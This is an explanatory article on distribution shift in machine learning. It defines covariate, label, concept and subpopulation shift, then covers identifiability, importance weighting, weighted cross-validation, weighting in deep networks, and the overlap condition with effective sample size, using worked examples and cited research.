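# Kinds of distribution shift: covariate, label, concept and subpopulation shift

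## Source and target distributions, and what a learner must assume

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a predictive model learned from and the data it is later used on. The textbook guarantees of machine learning hold when both datasets come from the same probability distribution, but in practice they often come from different ones. A model that was accurate last year can start making mistakes when a disease spreads, a hospital buys new scanners, or spammers change their wording. The main kinds of shift are covariate, label, concept and subpopulation shift, and the kind largely determines whether anyone can repair the model without collecting new labelled examples.

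Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a clinic that trains a model in August to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays. In the training data 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for several months the model flags about 0.1% of new patients. In January it flags 5%. The model is the same, so the mix of X-rays must have changed. The true rate may well be higher than 5%, since a model fitted when pneumonia was rare should tend to predict "healthy" in doubtful cases. The clinic has plenty of new X-rays but no new diagnoses, so without some assumption about what changed, it cannot determine the true rate or whether the model is still accurate.

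### Risk under the source and under the target

X is the input (here the X-ray) and Y is the label (pneumonia or not). A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of input and label, so it covers how common each sort of X-ray is, how common the disease is, and how the two are related. The training examples are independent draws from a joint distribution P, the source distribution. The cases that arrive once the model is in use come from a joint distribution Q, the target distribution. Distribution shift means that P and Q differ. Older texts call it dataset shift.

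A model is a function f that turns an input x into a prediction f(x), and a loss function ℓ(f(x), y) scores that prediction against the true label y. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of f under P is its expected (average) loss over the whole distribution:

R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for (x, y) drawn from P

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is just the probability of a mistake. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody has the whole distribution. Training therefore minimises the average loss over the n examples at hand:

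(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

This average is the *empirical risk*, and picking the f that minimizes it is *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. For any fixed f, the average approaches R(f, P) as n grows. The clinic, however, cares about R(f, Q), and ERM doesn't use Q, so more source data only gives a more precise estimate of R(f, P).

### Two ways to split a joint distribution

Any joint distribution splits into two factors, and there are two ways to do it:

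P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

The bar means "given". Both splits describe the same distribution. The left-hand split starts with how common each X-ray is, then gives how likely pneumonia is for a patient with that X-ray. The right-hand split starts with how common pneumonia is, then gives what the X-rays of people with or without pneumonia look like.

The main kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" is the statisticians' word for an input). In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes.

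An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of split matters. Suppose the only input is whether a patient coughs. Normally 1% of patients have pneumonia, 90% of those with pneumonia cough, and 10% of everyone else does. Out of 1,000 patients, 9 cough and have pneumonia while 99 cough without it, so a cough means pneumonia about 8% of the time. Now suppose an outbreak raises the rate of pneumonia to 20%, while the cough rates in both groups stay the same. Out of 1,000 patients, 180 now cough with pneumonia and 80 without it, so a cough means pneumonia about 69% of the time.

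Only P(Y) changed in the right-hand split, but both factors changed in the left-hand one. The share of patients with a cough rose from 10.8% to 26%, and the chance that a coughing patient has pneumonia rose from 8% to 69%. Someone who saw the extra coughing and assumed covariate shift would keep telling coughing patients that they probably did not have pneumonia. Lipton and colleagues use the same symptom to warn against that assumption in an epidemic. If concept shift means any change in P(Y|X), the outbreak is both label shift and concept shift, so the kinds are not exclusive.

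### What the learner has to work with

The January clinic has labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Researchers call this setting unsupervised domain adaptation, where a *domain* is one identifiable origin of data, such as a hospital, a camera, a country or a year. Another clinic might also have a few target labels, for example from fifty January patients whom a doctor has examined. Sometimes a learner has target labels without the matching inputs, such as a health agency's count of how many people have the disease this month.

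In *domain generalization*, the learner has no target data. It has labelled examples from several domains, perhaps five hospitals, and must predict at a sixth. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) calls this the best approximation to real prediction problems, since developers should expect differences that they did not foresee. This setting also relies the most on untested assumptions, because the learner observes nothing from the sixth hospital and has to assume that some statistical pattern shared by the five will hold there too.

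### Identifiability

*Identifiability* concerns whether the available data can answer a question, even in principle. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives a definition general enough for every case here. Consider all the possible worlds that the assumptions allow. Each world produces certain observations and has some value of the quantity of interest. The quantity is identifiable from a given set of observations if it has the same value in every allowed world that produces them.

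For the January clinic, a world is a pair (P, Q) of source and target distributions. The learner observes all of P but only the input distribution of Q, and wants to estimate Q(Y|X) or the target risk R(f, Q).

"Observations" here means whole distributions, as if the clinic had unlimited data. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the term in 1949, wanted to distinguish the limits that come from small samples from those that remain with infinite ones. For example, someone who knows only that a number's square is 4 can't tell whether the number is 2 or −2. Measuring the square more precisely won't help, but if they assume the number is positive, it must be 2.

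A shift can flip every label while leaving the inputs unchanged. The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example in *Environment and Distribution Shift*, where a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs under the source distribution P. Under the target distribution Q, the pictures are the same, but every cat is labelled a dog and every dog a cat, so Q(x) = P(x) and Q(y | x) = 1 − P(y | x). A classifier that was perfect under P is now wrong on every picture, and no number of unlabelled pictures would reveal the change.

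Could a cleverer learner protect itself? No. Consider two worlds, one where nothing changed and one where the labels flipped. On any picture, a given answer is right in one world and wrong in the other, so the error rates of any classifier in the two worlds add up to 1:

R(f, unchanged) + R(f, flipped) = 1

The learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. Whatever it does, its expected error is at least one half in one of them, which is no better than tossing a coin. A single labelled target picture would distinguish the two worlds if the original labels were free of noise.

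Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, uses the unrealistic example of cats becoming dogs overnight to argue that "any difference between P and Q" is too broad a definition of distribution shift to be useful on its own. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that a version of the same problem arises in a more realistic setting, for models that output a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. If the joint distribution may change in any way, more unlabelled target data give a more exact estimate of the input distribution but don't determine how the labels relate to the inputs.

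### What an assumption buys

An assumption works by striking worlds off the list. Under covariate shift, only worlds with Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X) remain, which rules out the flip. The target risk then becomes

R(f, Q) = Σₓ Q(x) Σ_y P(y | x) ℓ(f(x), y)

and the clinic can observe everything on the right, provided that every input it meets in January could also have occurred in the training data. (A learner usually puts this formula to work by weighting source examples with a density ratio, which is how many times more likely an example is under Q than under P.) Label shift strikes off a different set of worlds and leads to a different formula.

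Some assumptions are too weak to determine the target distribution. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) gives a simple case in which the inputs carry no information about the label. If sick and healthy people cough equally often, the share of people who cough is the same whether 1% or 20% of them are sick. Even if label shift holds exactly, the new rate of disease is not identifiable from coughs. An algorithm can still favor one rate over the others, but only because its designer built in that preference.

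Even an identifiable quantity can be practically impossible to learn from a sample of realistic size. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which source and target points alternate along a line. All the source points have label 0 and all the target points have label 1. Covariate shift holds because no point has two labels. If the points are dense, the two input distributions are also very close, since any stretch of the line holds nearly the same share of each. Yet the best threshold rule for the source points misclassifies every target point, except possibly one.

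The result hardly changes if the source gives the target's points a tiny probability instead of excluding them, because a finite sample would still almost never contain them. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is a rather weak assumption by itself, and that a learner also needs the source and target inputs to be similar and some single classifier to do well on both.

The clinic also can't check the assumption with the data it has, because testing whether P(Y|X) changed requires labels from the target. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), which derives a formula for the target risk when only some source cases have labels, notes that covariate shift is not directly testable from what its learner observes. Without target labels, the case for an assumption has to rest on knowledge of how the data came about.

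### Where the names came from

The taxonomy started from that knowledge. The term "covariate shift" dates to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira, and the first book on the wider subject, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, came out in 2009. Its opening chapter, by Amos Storkey, described six cases, including covariate shift and "prior probability shift", the older name for label shift. Storkey tied each case to a graphical model, a diagram of which variables generate which. The inputs generate the label in the model for covariate shift, while the label generates the inputs in the one for prior probability shift.

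In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) reviewed the literature and found at least six names for the general problem, including "changing environments", "contrast mining" and "fracture points". The bigger problem was that definitions of "covariate shift" conflicted. Most authors used it for a change in the inputs with P(Y|X) fixed, one paper defined it as a change *in* P(Y|X), and another contained two definitions that were not equivalent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed one formal definition for each kind of shift.

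The cleanup worked only in part, and the paper itself contains an error. Its formal definition of prior probability shift correctly holds P(X|Y) fixed, but its closing summary prints P(Y|X) instead. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) makes the same error in its definition of label shift. The error matters because if P(Y|X) stays fixed and the frequency of labels changes, the distribution of inputs must have changed, so the definition describes a case of covariate shift.

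The basic vocabulary is otherwise settled. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, still sorts shifts into covariate, label and concept shift. Some synonyms remain in use, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) lists "population drift" for covariate shift and "target shift" for label shift. It also reports the more serious criticism that assuming covariate shift or label shift alone is not enough for common tasks.

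### Causal and anticausal problems

Storkey's diagrams suggest that the best available reason for expecting one kind of shift over another is the direction of causation between input and label. Predicting lung cancer from smoking habits is a *causal* problem, because the input causes the label. If people smoke less than they did when the training data were collected, P(X) changes. There is no reason to expect the effect of tobacco on lungs to change as well, so P(Y|X) should stay the same, and covariate shift is the natural assumption.

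In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so the label causes the input, and the problem is *anticausal*. An outbreak changes P(Y) without changing how the disease affects a patient, which suggests label shift. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) point out in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that recognizing handwritten digits is also anticausal, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image.

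Both arguments rely on a principle that Schölkopf and colleagues state as an assumption. The mechanism that turns a cause into its effect carries no information about how often the cause occurs, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. The principle fails in the reverse direction because P(disease | cough) depends on how common the disease is, as the outbreak showed. Schölkopf and colleagues also assume that no hidden third factor drives both variables, and they warn that we cannot tell which variable is the cause from the joint distribution without further assumptions.

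Moreno-Torres and colleagues included the direction of causation in their definitions, so that covariate shift occurs only in causal problems and prior probability shift only in anticausal ones. Most later authors rightly dropped this restriction. Suppose a study of smoking recruits equal numbers of cancer patients and healthy people, without regard to their habits. P(Y) is then far from its value in the population, but P(X|Y) is unchanged. This is label shift, even though smoking causes the cancer. Similarly, if a clinic gives priority to patients with a fever, and fever is among the inputs, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) doesn't. This is covariate shift, even though the disease causes the fever. D2L adds that when the input fully determines the label, both assumptions can hold together, whichever way the causation runs.

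Recent definitions mostly classify a shift only by which factor changed, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) does for models that predict students' answers. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) calls label shift "commonly associated" with anticausal problems, which seems about right. Causal direction is evidence about what will stay fixed, but other factors, such as sample selection, can override it.

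The table below follows the same approach and extends a similar table by Michel. In subpopulation shift, P is modeled as a mixture of groups, such as dialects in a collection of text, and only the proportions of the groups change. Domain shift and temporal shift are named for where or when the data arose, so which factor changed can't be inferred from the name alone.

| Kind | What changes | What stays fixed |
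|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The distribution of X | The distribution of Y given X |
| Label shift | The distribution of Y | The distribution of X given Y |
| Concept shift | The distribution of Y given X | Nothing else by definition, though some authors also fix the distribution of X |
| Subpopulation shift | The proportions of the groups | The joint distribution within each group |
| Domain shift | The source of the data, such as the hospital or camera | Nothing by definition |
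| Temporal shift | The time at which the data arose | Nothing by definition |

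## Covariate shift and correction by reweighting

Under covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs changes, so Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X). This equality has to hold only for inputs that can occur in the target distribution.

The usual correction, *importance weighting*, is to weight the training examples. If one kind of patient is three times as common in the target as in the source, each such patient in the training data counts three times. Survey statisticians did much the same long before the term "covariate shift" was used, weighting each respondent by the inverse of their chance of being selected.

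### Deriving the weights

Covariate shift puts P(y | x), which the source data can teach us, in place of Q(y | x) in the target risk:

R(f, Q) = Σₓ Σ_y Q(x) P(y | x) ℓ(f(x), y)

Next, we multiply and divide by P(x). This step requires *overlap*, meaning that P(x) is above zero wherever Q(x) is. Otherwise, we would be dividing by zero.

R(f, Q) = Σₓ Σ_y P(x) P(y | x) × [Q(x) / P(x)] × ℓ(f(x), y)

Since P(x) P(y | x) is the source joint distribution, the right-hand side is an average over source examples:

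R(f, Q) = E[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)], for (x, y) drawn from P, where w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

The weight w(x) is the density ratio. (For continuous inputs, densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums.) A learner with n labelled source examples can therefore minimize a weighted version of the empirical risk:

(1/n) × [w(x₁) ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + w(xₙ) ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

For any fixed f, the expected value of this sum equals the target risk if the weights are correct. The weights depend only on the inputs, so the learner can estimate them from unlabelled target data.

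Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, derive the same formula from the ratio of the joint distributions, Q(x, y) / P(x, y). Weighting by this ratio would correct any kind of shift, given overlap. The ratio equals Q(x) / P(x) times Q(y | x) / P(y | x), and the second factor is 1 under covariate shift. If the relation between inputs and labels has changed, the weights Q(x) / P(x) don't correct for that change because they omit the second factor.

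### A small example

Suppose a drug comes in three doses. A low dose does nothing, a medium dose cures the patient, and a high dose is toxic. The source hospital mostly gives low doses and the target hospital mostly gives high ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| Dose | Patient recovers? | Share in source | Share in target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Medium | Yes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
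| High | No | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

The model can only predict recovery above a single cut-off dose or below it. No such rule is right for all three doses. Out of 100 source patients, the rule "medium or more" is wrong about the 20 on a high dose, while "medium or less" is wrong about the 50 on a low dose. Unweighted training picks "medium or more", which is wrong about 60% of the target patients.

With weights, the 20 mistakes of "medium or more" count as 20 × 3 = 60, and the 50 mistakes of "medium or less" count as 50 × 0.2 = 10. Weighted training therefore picks "medium or less" without using any target labels, and this rule is wrong about only 10% of target patients.

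A table with a separate prediction for each dose, used in place of the cut-off, would predict "no, yes, no" and make no mistakes at either hospital, with or without weights. The weights mattered only because no single cut-off could fit that pattern, so every cut-off got some patients wrong and the weights determined which ones.

### Shimodaira's result

A model class is *well-specified* if it contains the true distribution of Y given X, as the table does, and *misspecified* if it doesn't. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), Shimodaira showed that the right weights depend on this distinction. The paper studies maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. This is ordinary empirical risk minimization with the loss −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives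 the true label.

As the sample grows, the density ratio becomes the best weight for a misspecified model, but a well-specified model is best fitted to unweighted data.

Feng and Tian give a short proof of the main reason reweighting does not help a well-specified model. At any single input, the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are the true ones. A well-specified model has one parameter setting that achieves this at every input, so that setting is also best for any mixture of inputs, including both the source and the target. Unweighted training already approaches this setting, and unequal weights only make the estimate noisier.

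For misspecified models the difference can be large. Kanamori and Shimodaira give an example in the 2009 book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, in which they fit a straight line to data from the curve y = −x + x³ plus noise. The source inputs are centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the target inputs on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The curve falls near zero and rises further out. With unlimited data, the best line has a slope of 0.5 for the source and −0.73 for the target, so the unweighted line slopes the wrong way for the target. Kanamori and Shimodaira fitted a weighted line to 100 source points, and it was close to the line they got from 100 fresh target points.

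With a sample of moderate size, the best weighting lies between no weighting and the full density ratio. One option is to raise the ratio to a power λ between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). Shimodaira derived a formula for choosing λ that adds the weighted training loss to a penalty for unstable estimates. In the example, it gives λ = 0.56. Shimodaira wrote in the 2009 book that this formula was the real focus of the 2000 paper, since the weighting itself was old.

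### Storkey's objection

Storkey, in the same book, objected that covariate shift shouldn't need any correction, because the correct prediction at x depends on P(Y | x), not on how common x is. For example, leaving aside passive smoking, a smoker's risk of lung cancer doesn't change when other people quit.

Storkey argues that weighting improves the straight line because it changes the model. The weighted line does not have to fit source data from regions where target inputs are rare, so comparing it with an unweighted line means comparing a local model with a global one. A more flexible model could fit both regions, which would make the weights unnecessary. According to Storkey, weighting saves the computing effort of fitting parts of the curve that no prediction will use.

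This is correct, and the table of doses illustrates it, but that table is easy to fill because it has only three entries. A table for twenty inputs with three values each would have about 3.5 billion entries, more than any hospital has patients. With limited data, a learner often needs a simple model, and simple models are usually misspecified.

Other contributors to the book took similar positions in its closing chapter. Arthur Gretton reported that with plenty of data and careful tuning, the gains from weighting were "fairly small, and not always advantageous". The gains were larger when researchers chose a simpler model because they wanted to interpret it or had few examples, as in brain imaging. Shimodaira accepted that a sufficiently complicated model would avoid the problem, but thought that good models with a modest number of parameters were hard to find outside very simple applications.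 By then Shimodaira was working on evolutionary trees, where the models were "always misspecified considerably".

### How well unweighted training can do

For well-specified models, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a much stronger result than Shimodaira's. Shimodaira had compared plain maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of itself, in the limit of unlimited data. Ge and colleagues compared it with every possible algorithm, for finite samples. They showed that maximum likelihood on the source data alone is *minimax optimal*: up to a constant factor, no algorithm has a better worst case over the possible true parameters. Its excess risk (the target risk minus that of the true model) is of order

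Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

Here n is the number of source examples, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and the target. Each describes how steeply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values. If the source loss rises steeply in some direction, even a small error in that direction makes the fit clearly worse, so the source data give a precise estimate along it. The inverse, I_S⁻¹, therefore measures how uncertain the parameters remain after training, while I_T measures how much a given error in them raises the target loss. The trace Tr (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) combines the two, and it is large when the source data leave the parameters uncertain in directions that strongly affect the target loss.

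If nothing has shifted, the two matrices cancel and the trace is the number of parameters, d. Ge and colleagues also work out the trace for linear regression with independent, normally distributed inputs that have mean zero and variance 1 in the source. If the target inputs have their mean shifted by a vector α and have variance σ², the trace is ‖α‖² + σ²d. With ten inputs, unchanged variance and each mean shifted by three standard deviations, the trace rises from 10 to 90 + 10 = 100, so the learner needs about ten times as much source data for the same accuracy. The density ratio in this example has no upper limit, which would be a serious problem for a weighted method, but plain maximum likelihood doesn't use the ratio.

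Ge and colleagues argue that large models are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified, but their theorem applies only once n passes a threshold that grows with the number of parameters. For the ten-input regression above, the threshold is around 1,000 examples, up to constant and logarithmic factors. A large neural network often has more parameters than training examples, and then the theorem doesn't apply. Ge and colleagues also point to a proof by Ma, Pathak and Wainwright that training without weights can be suboptimal for some very flexible models that have no fixed number of parameters.

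Ge and colleagues confirm that when the model is misspecified, plain maximum likelihood can miss the best available fit even with unlimited data, while the weighted version finds it. Their guarantee for the weighted version requires a bounded density ratio, and they prove this version optimal only for specially constructed cases. The theory is therefore much less complete than for well-specified models.

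### Cross-validation with weights

Weights can also help in choosing between models, even models trained without them. People usually choose between a simple model and a complicated one by *cross-validation*. They divide the labelled data into k parts, train on all but one, measure the loss on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. The average loss estimates how the model will do on new data from the source distribution. Under covariate shift, the model with the lowest source risk may be a bad choice for the target.

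Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed weighting the held-out losses. If f₋ⱼ is the model trained without part j, the loss on an example (x, y) from part j becomes

w(x) ℓ(f₋ⱼ(x), y)

and everything else stays the same. The held-out example played no part in training f₋ⱼ, so f₋ⱼ counts as a fixed model and the weighted-risk identity applies to it directly. When each part is a single example, the expected value of the estimate is exactly the target risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The proof works for any loss function, any model and any training method, including the 0-or-1 loss that earlier methods couldn't handle. It does assume that the density ratio is known and finite.

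Sugiyama and colleagues tested the method by fitting a straight line to a wavy curve, with 150 source points centred on 1 and target points centred on 2. They chose the power λ for the training weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average target error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with weighted cross-validation. Choosing the best λ each time using the target labels would have given 0.069. Ordinary cross-validation does so badly because it scores each line on the source, where the unweighted fit is hard to beat. The experiment used the true densities, but they report very similar results with densities estimated from data.

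Sugiyama later used this method to answer Storkey. Even if a sufficiently complex model needs no weights, a model that is too complex will overfit, so one has to compare candidates to find the right level of complexity. Some of those candidates will be misspecified, and without weights the comparison is biased for these models, which are the ones it should rule out. This reply is convincing, at least where no target labels are available.

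Storkey said that only "the most foolhardy practitioner" would use such predictions without checking them on labelled target data at some stage. Once those labels are available, a direct check is better than a weighted one.

### Neural networks

In the dose example, the weights determined which patients the cut-off would get wrong. A large neural network can usually get every training example right, so it isn't obvious what effect weights would have on it.

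In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 training images of each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They weighted one class more heavily than the other, at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256, and tracked how many test images each network classified as dogs. The weights had a large effect early in training, but for most of the ratios it had vanished after 1,000 passes through the data. The same thing happened when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases.

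On average, 82% of the networks trained with different importance weights agreed on the label of a test image, against 78% of networks trained with the same importance weights but different random starting points. The first figure is slightly inflated because each of those networks' answers was a majority vote over nine runs. Still, even very large changes to the importance weights seem to have mattered no more than running the training again.

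L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, restored some of the effect of weighting. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not, although people often treat the two as interchangeable. Byrd and Lipton considered this reliance on L2 regularization awkward for practitioners, who would have to tune an unrelated penalty to get the right amount of weighting.

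After a network has classified every training example correctly, the usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the network grows more confident, so the parameters keep growing. For a linear classifier, earlier theory shows that the boundary then approaches the *maximum-margin* separator, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple argument that weights don't change this separator. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies of a point don't change where the widest gap is.

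Wang and colleagues attribute this to the loss function rather than the size of the network. If m is the margin by which an example is on the correct side of the decision boundary, cross-entropy shrinks roughly like e⁻ᵐ for large m. Multiplying the loss by 256 is then the same as subtracting about 5.5 from m, which hardly matters once the margins are in the hundreds. They propose a loss that shrinks more slowly, like 1/m. Multiplying this loss by 256 is the same as dividing m by 256, which matters however large the margins get.

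On an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 and on photographs of celebrities, the new loss with weights beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9% in test accuracy. They also analysed a simplified problem in which one class is rare in training but as common as the other in the target. The maximum-margin classifier's error on this problem is at least 1/8, while their method's error goes to zero as the sample grows when it uses the cube of the usual weights. The weighted-risk identity gives the right weights for estimating the target risk, but these aren't necessarily the best weights for finding a good classifier after long training.

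The same analysis shows why a perfect fit to the training data doesn't make a model well-specified in Shimodaira's sense. The maximum-margin classifier gets every training example right and doesn't depend on the weights, yet it does badly on the target distribution. Storkey argues that weights are unnecessary once the model has the correct P(Y|X), but a network can fit its training set without learning it.

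Most of this evidence comes from weights set by class or by group. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat-and-dog experiments on a smaller scale and found that the effect of the weights disappeared after about 230 passes. L2 regularization again restored some of it, but only when the training classes were balanced. Vo then tested covariate shift directly by training networks to separate animals from vehicles while changing the ratio of cats to dogs, or of cars to trucks, between training and testing. Weighting made no difference, but every network scored about 50%, including one trained without any shift. That is no better than guessing on a task that should be easy for these networks, so the set-up was probably faulty. The experiment therefore can't show whether weights help under covariate shift.

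## The overlap condition and the cost of large weights

Reweighting can make rare examples count for more, but it can't supply examples that the source never produces, so the derivation of the weights required *overlap*, meaning that P(x) > 0 wherever Q(x) > 0. For continuous inputs, any set of inputs with probability zero under P must also have probability zero under Q. *Strict overlap* also requires the density ratio w(x) = Q(x) / P(x) to be at most some constant C for every x.

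Researchers who estimate the effects of treatments use a two-sided version of the same conditions. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, compare a treated group with an untreated one. To apply their definitions here, pool the source and target cases, and let e(x) be the probability that a pooled case with input x came from the target. Overlap then means 0 < e(x) < 1, and strict overlap means η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η for some η between 0 and 0.5. If π is the target's share of the pool, Bayes' theorem gives

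w(x) = [(1 − π) / π] × e(x) / (1 − e(x))

With equal shares and η = 0.1, every weight lies between 1/9 and 9. Reweighting from source to target needs only the upper limit, because source cases that are rare in the target are wasted but do no other harm.

### Outside the source's support

Suppose the target hospital in the dose example gives 10% of its patients a very high dose that the source hospital never uses. The covariate shift assumption lets us substitute P(Y|X) for Q(Y|X), but P(Y|X) is undefined at this dose. The source hospital's data would be the same whether all of these patients recovered or none did.

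The target risk is then identifiable only up to a range. If a share δ of target cases lies outside the source's support, the risk under 0-1 loss is the contribution from cases inside the support plus an amount between 0 and δ, so here the range is 10 percentage points wide. More source data won't narrow it. The weighted risk leaves these patients out, and the only sign of this is that the true weights average 1 − δ over the source instead of 1.

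A fitted line or a neural network will still produce a prediction for the very high dose, but that prediction is an extrapolation. Extrapolating can be reasonable, for example when the true relation is a straight line, because the responses at low doses then determine those at high ones. This is why the guarantee of Ge and colleagues for well-specified models didn't need a bounded density ratio. The justification then comes from the assumed model, which the source data can't test at the new dose.

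The other option is *trimming*, which drops the cases without overlap. D'Amour and colleagues point out that this generally changes the quantity being estimated, since the answer now describes only the patients who remain. (Methods that divide a drop in accuracy among its causes also work on inputs common to both distributions.)

### Effective sample size

Overlap makes the weighted risk correct on average, but a few large weights can still make it very noisy. Take n source examples with weights w₁, …, wₙ, and suppose their losses are independent and have the same variance σ², whatever the weight. For given weights, the variance of the weighted average loss is

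σ² × (w₁² + … + wₙ²) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)²

A plain average of k target losses would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives

k = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The true weights have mean 1 under the source, so for large n the top approaches n² and the bottom approaches n × E_P[w²], where E_P is the average over the source distribution. The *effective sample size* is therefore

n_eff = n / E_P[w²]

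Since the mean weight is 1, E_P[w²] is 1 plus the variance of the weights. In the dose example the weights are 0.2, 1 and 3, so E_P[w²] = 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.12. A weighted estimate from 100 source patients is therefore about as precise as an estimate from 100 / 2.12 ≈ 47 target patients.

The formula is a rule of thumb because the exact variance depends on E_P[w²ℓ²]. When a model's losses are small where the weights are large, the variance will be lower than the formula implies.

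### Shifting a normal distribution

Let the source input be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target have mean m and the same variance. Dividing one density by the other gives w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2). For a standard normal x, the average of exp(tx) is exp(t²/2), so

E_P[w²] = exp(−m²) × E_P[exp(2mx)] = exp(−m²) × exp(2m²) = exp(m²)

If the inputs are independent, their density ratios multiply, and so do the values of E_P[w²]. A shift of 0.5 in each of d inputs therefore gives E_P[w²] = exp(0.25d).

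| Shift, in standard deviations | E_P[w²] | What 10,000 source examples are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1, in one input | 2.7 | 3,700 |
| 2, in one input | 55 | 180 |
| 3, in one input | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| 0.5, in each of 20 inputs | 148 | 67 |
| 0.5, in each of 100 inputs | 7 × 10¹⁰ | Practically nothing |

Overlap holds in every row, but with a shift of 3, half the target cases lie above x = 3, where only about 13 of 10,000 source examples fall. The observed weights can also understate the problem. The inputs that contribute most to E_P[w²] lie around x = 6, where a source example turns up about once in a billion draws, so an effective sample size computed from the observed weights will usually be much higher than 1.2.

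Strict overlap fails in every row, because the ratio exp(mx − m²/2) has no upper limit. D'Amour and colleagues note that for normal inputs their two-sided condition holds only if the two distributions are identical. The one-sided condition is easier to meet if the source varies more than the target. With a source standard deviation of 1.5 and a target standard deviation of 1, the ratio never exceeds 1.5 × exp(0.4m²), which is about 7.4 for m = 2.

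The variance of a weighted estimate can stay moderate even when the density ratio is unbounded. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a source that is uniform between 0 and 1 and a target with density −log(x). The ratio goes to infinity as x approaches 0, but E_P[w²] is only 2, so weighting halves the effective sample size. The variance depends on how often very large weights occur, and here they are rare.

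### More covariates, less overlap

The main theorem of D'Amour and colleagues covers distributions of any shape, so the pattern in the last rows of the table is not specific to normal distributions. For any numerical summary g of the inputs, such as their sum, the mean changes from source to target by E_P[(w − 1)(g − E_P[g])]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the source standard deviation of g times √(E_P[w²] − 1). So if the mean of any summary changes by k source standard deviations, E_P[w²] is at least 1 + k².

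Small shifts add up in such a summary. If 100 independent inputs, each with standard deviation 1, all move up by 0.5, their sum moves up by 50 and has a standard deviation of 10. The sum therefore shifts by k = 5 standard deviations, so E_P[w²] is at least 26 for distributions of any shape.

Strict overlap caps E_P[w²] at a value that doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so the average shift per input has to shrink as inputs are added. With η = 0.1, equal shares and p independent inputs of variance 1, the average difference in means can be at most 2.67/√p, which is 0.27 standard deviations for 100 inputs and 0.027 for 10,000. The limit need not shrink if the inputs are highly correlated. For example, a thousand measurements that all reflect the same few underlying quantities add little new information about which population a case came from.

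D'Amour and colleagues also state the result in terms of classifiers. Under strict overlap, no classifier can tell source from target cases with accuracy above 1 − η. When 100 independent normal inputs each shift by 0.5, the best classifier is right 99.4% of the time, although any single input alone would give only 60% accuracy. Trimming to cases with e(x) between 0.1 and 0.9 would then keep at most (1 − 0.994) / 0.1, or about 6%, of the pooled cases.

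This conflicts with the usual way of making covariate shift believable, which is to add covariates. Suppose the target hospital has older patients, and age affects the risk of disease even for patients with the same X-ray. If age is not among the inputs, P(Y|X) differs between the hospitals, and adding it may fix that. But age is then one more input on which the hospitals differ. If the inputs include the scanner model and the hospitals own different models, there is no overlap.

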